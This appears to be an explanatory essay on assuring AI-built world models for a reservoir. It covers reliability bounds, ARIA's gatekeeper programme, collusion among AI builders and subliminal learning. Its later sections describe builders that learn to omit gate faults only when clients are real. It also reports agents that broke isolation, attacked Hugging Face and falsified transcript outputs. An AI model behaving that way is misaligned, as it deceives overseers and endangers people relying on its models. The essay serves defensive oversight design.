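Engineers still disagree about how to put numbers on such arguments. When a claim depends on several assumptions all being true, they can multiply their confidence in each or, if the assumptions may be related, add up their doubts and subtract the total from 100%. For twenty assumptions at 99% each, multiplying gives 82% and adding the doubts gives 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are very low and hardly depend on how the argument works. They use a different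 method for separate reasons that support the same claim, so that another reason can raise confidence.

### Multiplying without assuming independence

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where engineers can multiply two probabilities even if the systems' failures are related. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so engineers assume it contains faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

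Call the main system A and the backup B. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a random demand. Let pB be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Both can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

We can't multiply the two systems' failure rates, because some demands may be hard for both. But B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, and a hard demand can't change that. So once we know pA and pB, we learn nothing more about whether B is perfect from A's failure on one demand. The bound assumes the worst case for an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.

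In practice, engineers have to estimate both numbers, and their doubts may be related. If A fails in testing because somebody misunderstood the requirements, they will also worry about B. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for the chance of such a shared problem:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, which give a bound of about 2 in 100,000. The bound can't fall below C, however good the two systems are.

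They also describe a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that needs no estimate of how the doubts are related. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is too. The engineers can then be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

### Could a world model be the perfect channel?

Littlewood and Rushby think perfection is the wrong standard for a model of the outside world, because such a model works better in some situations than others. They describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. A monitor on the plane was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of bad data. The plane really was rolling that fast, so the monitor flagged one of its data connections as faulty and triggered a reset, which blanked the cockpit displays while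 the pilots were trying to recover.

The water-balance equation has the same weakness. Two ordinary world models are like two copies of system A, so the bound doesn't apply to them. The program that checks a plan against a model is a better candidate for B, because it can be small and engineers can prove it correct. But the bound would then cover only mistakes in the checking, and an error in the model would still count toward C.

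There may be an exception, although Littlewood and Rushby don't discuss it. The bound requires only that B never approve an unsafe plan, even if B predicts the water level incorrectly. An extremely cautious model might meet that requirement. Suppose it assumes that both gates are stuck shut and that 600 cubic meters of water a second flow in for six hours. The water would rise 6.48 m, so the model approves a plan only if the level starts below 3.52 m.

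This model covers jammed gates and the snowmelt storm, but the owner would have to keep the reservoir about two-thirds empty. The model could still be wrong. If the reservoir's surface area is 1.6 km² instead of 2 km², the same water would raise the level by 8.1 m, to more than 11.6 m.

### What ARIA now plans

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for building and checking world models. The program has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, published in 2024, was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

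In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), version 2.0 of the program's thesis, program director Nora Ammann explains why the plan changed. AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that let large groups of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. It is also funding applications, starting with cybersecurity. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

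The tools are meant to handle uncertainty whether or not people can express it as probabilities, so an owner could use either a weighted average of models or an unweighted set. ARIA also wants people to audit the specifications and assumptions. The thesis doesn't call for separate teams to build models of the same system, although such teams could presumably use the tools.

The plan also includes checking, while a system is running, whether new observations fit its world model. In the snowmelt storm, the equation predicts a rise of 9 cm in the first hour, but the water rises 27 cm. The owner would know something was wrong more than an hour before the water passed 10.0 m, without needing a second model.

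### How many safe plans will the owner refuse?

Each additional model can also reject safe plans. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 5% of them, independently of the others. With the same missed dangers as before, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Unsafe plans accepted per million | Safe plans refused |
|---|---|---|
| One model approves | 10,000 | 5% |
| Two of three approve | 2,191 | 0.7% |
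| All three approve | 2,000.5 | 14% |
| All four approve | 2,000.0 | 19% |

Here a majority vote gives almost the same protection as requiring all three approvals, but refuses far fewer safe plans. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 plans a year, one of them unsafe. If a flood costs $100 million and refusing a safe plan costs $10,000, the expected cost is about $0.3 million a year with the majority vote and $1.6 million with all three approvals.

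This result assumes that a danger is missed either by all three models together or by each model independently. Suppose instead that 5% of unsafe plans are dangerous only because a gate may jam. The equation and the statistical model would outvote the automaton on all of those plans, adding about $5 million a year to the expected cost. An owner who doesn't know which weaknesses the models share has good reason to require all three to approve a plan.

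Designers may be tempted to ignore a lone warning because it is usually a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on 8 February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

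The owner should also have a backup plan that has passed the same checks, so that there is a safe alternative if the main plan is rejected. Ammann describes similar systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where the guarantee covers all three working together.

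## Can AI builders be kept separate?

AI builders can be kept only partly separate. A developer can choose language models from different companies and run each builder on its own machine, but it is much harder to rule out that the builders have learned the same habits or found a way to communicate. If they have, they might all leave the same danger out of their models because doing so serves a goal they learned in training. The evidence in earlier sections doesn't cover this case, because it came from builders who were trying to get the right answer.

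### When an omission pays

Suppose two AI systems each write a model of the reservoir, and their developers rewarded both during training for writing models that clients accepted. A model that includes gate faults rejects more plans, so clients send it back more often. Both systems may have learned, without communicating with each other, that leaving out gate faults leads to more reward.

The builders' error rates on practice jobs wouldn't show how likely this is. Say each builder honestly forgets gate faults with probability p, independently of the other, and there is also a chance s that both have learned to leave them out whenever the client is real. Then

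P(both leave out gate faults) = s + (1 − s) × p²

If p is 1 in 1,000 and s is 1%, the result is about 1%, which is 10,000 times the one in a million estimated from the practice jobs. The term s has the same effect as the shared doubt C in Littlewood and Rushby's bound. More practice jobs can't reduce s if builders with the bad habit do just as well in practice as builders without it. By Bayes' rule, s would still be 1% after a thousand good practice jobs.

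### Why collusion might fail

Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that people can prevent AI systems from colluding, even if the systems are far more intelligent than people and nobody trusts any of them. He was answering a common view that such systems would inevitably cooperate against us, which would make it useless to have one check another. His 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that disrupt it. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to the reservoir.

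| Collusion is easier if | It is harder if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to | Ten builders instead of two |
| It works even when some refuse | One refusal ruins it | A warning from any model blocks the plan |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals | One builder earns rewards for finding dangers that another missed |
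| They can communicate freely | They have only a few limited channels | Each builder sends its finished model to the owner and nothing else |
| They decide repeatedly and can see each other's actions | They decide once and see little | Each builder starts every job with no memory of earlier ones |
| They all know their situation | They lack that knowledge | No builder knows who else is modeling the reservoir |

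Drexler thinks these precautions are practical because developers have other reasons to take most of them. For example, competing systems produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more weak answers. He would also divide up large tasks, so that some AI systems propose plans, people choose one with advice from other systems, specialized agents carry it out, and further systems monitor the work and report to people. At the reservoir, then, the AI that proposes gate settings would not write the model used to evaluate them.

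The second condition depends on how the owner combines the models. Suppose each builder has a 70% chance of going along with an omission, and the builders decide independently. If one honest builder's model is enough to block a plan, the omission survives only if every builder goes along. The probability of that is 0.7³, or about 34%, with three builders and about 3% with ten. If the owner instead takes a majority vote among three models, the omission survives whenever at least two builders go along, which happens about 78% of the time.

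### The same choice without a message

Critics of Drexler's argument doubt that AI systems would decide independently, especially if they share a lineage. If ten copies of one language model receive the same request, whatever leads one copy to leave out gate faults will probably lead the others to do the same. In the extreme case, all the copies decide alike, and the omission survives 70% of the time however many copies there are. Preventing them from communicating doesn't change this, because they decide alike without communicating.

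This objection seems right about copies, but Drexler already lists similarity as a danger. The objection is a reason to treat ten copies as one builder. Models from the same company may deserve some of the same suspicion, since they also share more unintentional errors than models from different companies.

The critics also argue that very intelligent systems could collude even if they are not copies. If twenty of them would all do better by cooperating, each could predict what the others will probably do, and cooperate if it expects enough of them to do the same. An owner who relied on keeping them apart would be betting that systems much more intelligent than any person couldn't find a way around the arrangement. Nobody can test this yet on systems that capable. Drexler needs only one arrangement in which collusion fails, which would disprove the claim that collusion is inevitable, but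 neither side has a proof.

Another worry is that AI systems assigned to catch each other lying have to reason about lying, which may be a dangerous skill to encourage. N-version modeling can largely avoid this problem because a builder needs to know about water and gates but doesn't need to know that other builders exist.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Builders that never communicate can still share a habit if a developer trained one on text another produced. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the text is unrelated to the habit, and called the effect subliminal learning.

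Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, then asked it 50 questions about things like its favorite animal, 100 times each. When the teacher loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's standard instructions.

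A developer who read all 10,000 lists would have found only numbers. None of these experiments tested whether a tendency to leave out gate faults can spread in the same way. If it can, inspecting the training data may not reveal it.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models, the pretrained models that developers turn into finished ones. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated requests. A Qwen student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student based on Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a similar student whose teacher had no special training. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy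 to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

These results suggest using builders with different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that doing so weakens the effect but doesn't always remove it. They trained thousands of small student models on numbers from teacher models with a favorite animal, then counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than any student in a control group did.

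| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
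| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The rises are in percentage points, and most of the rises between different models are small. The largest rises often came after so much training that the students had become worse at language in general. Many of the experiments used models with only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is even within one model. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. In their experiments it mostly disappeared when the student's instructions changed between training and testing. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without its standard instructions. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues got the effect in a small model after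 adjusting all the weights.

The most worrying result for N-version modeling is that a student can inherit a habit that appears only in certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a request included a woman's name. Students then trained only on number lists, learning from the probabilities that the teachers gave to each possible next number. They answered in French 23.5% of the time when a request included a woman's name, and never when it included a man's name or no name. These probabilities carry more information than the lists themselves. A student trained on the lists alone reached 17.0% at best, with a dataset 50 times larger.

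If a developer tested the students only on requests without women's names, the students' error rate would look like zero no matter how many requests the developer tried. Likewise, any number of tests with fictional clients could miss builders that leave out gate faults only when the client is real.

### Isolation that failed

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A reservoir owner who hears that several AI builders worked in isolation should therefore ask how anyone checked that they did.

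The records of agents' work also need checking. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. In more than 7% of these, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command. The investigators found that the false entries they saw were easy to notice, and they found no case in which an agent had altered the original source of the transcripts.

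Most of the activity came from a single model, so the incident doesn't test Drexler's claim about systems with different histories and opposing goals.

### What separate builders would need

For human checkers, the rules on bridges and aircraft mostly specify who may check whose work. An owner who uses AI builders would have to ask for more:

| Requirement | What someone can check today | What remains uncertain |
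|---|---|---|
| Different developers and base models | The names of the models and, for some open models, their ancestry | Whether a developer trained one model on another's output |
| Different training data | The developer's records, if it opens them | Habits that the data pass on without showing them |
| Different sources and tools | The files and software libraries that each builder used | Ideas that the builders learned from the same texts |
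| No channel between builders | Network settings, shared storage and traffic | A channel that nobody thought to look for |
| No reward for the same omission | The stated rewards, if the developer discloses them | What the builders actually learned from them |
| Complete records that builders can't change | Where the developer stores them and who can edit them | Whether they cover everything the builders did |

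The sources, tools and known channels are the easiest to check, and the owner can do so without the developers' help by running the builders on their own computers. The owner can also test the isolation by giving one builder a made-up fact, such as a false name for a gate, and searching the other models for it. Finding the name there would show that the builders were not separate, but they may have shared something else even if it doesn't appear.

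Only the developers can see the training records, and even those may not be conclusive, because a teacher's stated preferences don't fully predict what it passes on. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers that held a preference about equally strongly could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where it appeared in the documents they had learned it from.

The owner can make a deliberate omission harder by hiding which jobs matter. For example, the owner could order models of twenty reservoirs, some of them invented, and use identical wording and include gate repair records in every order. A builder that wanted to leave out gate faults only for real reservoirs would have to work out which ones were real. If it couldn't, it would either leave the faults out of the invented cases too, where the owner can safely check for the omission, or not leave them out at all. A capable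 AI may still be able to tell which reservoirs are real, perhaps by recognizing a river.

Proofs don't require separate builders, because a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. No such program exists for the world model, so separate builders matter most there.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. An owner could write similar terms into a contract, letting an outside investigator read the builders' original records whenever two models shared a suspicious omission.
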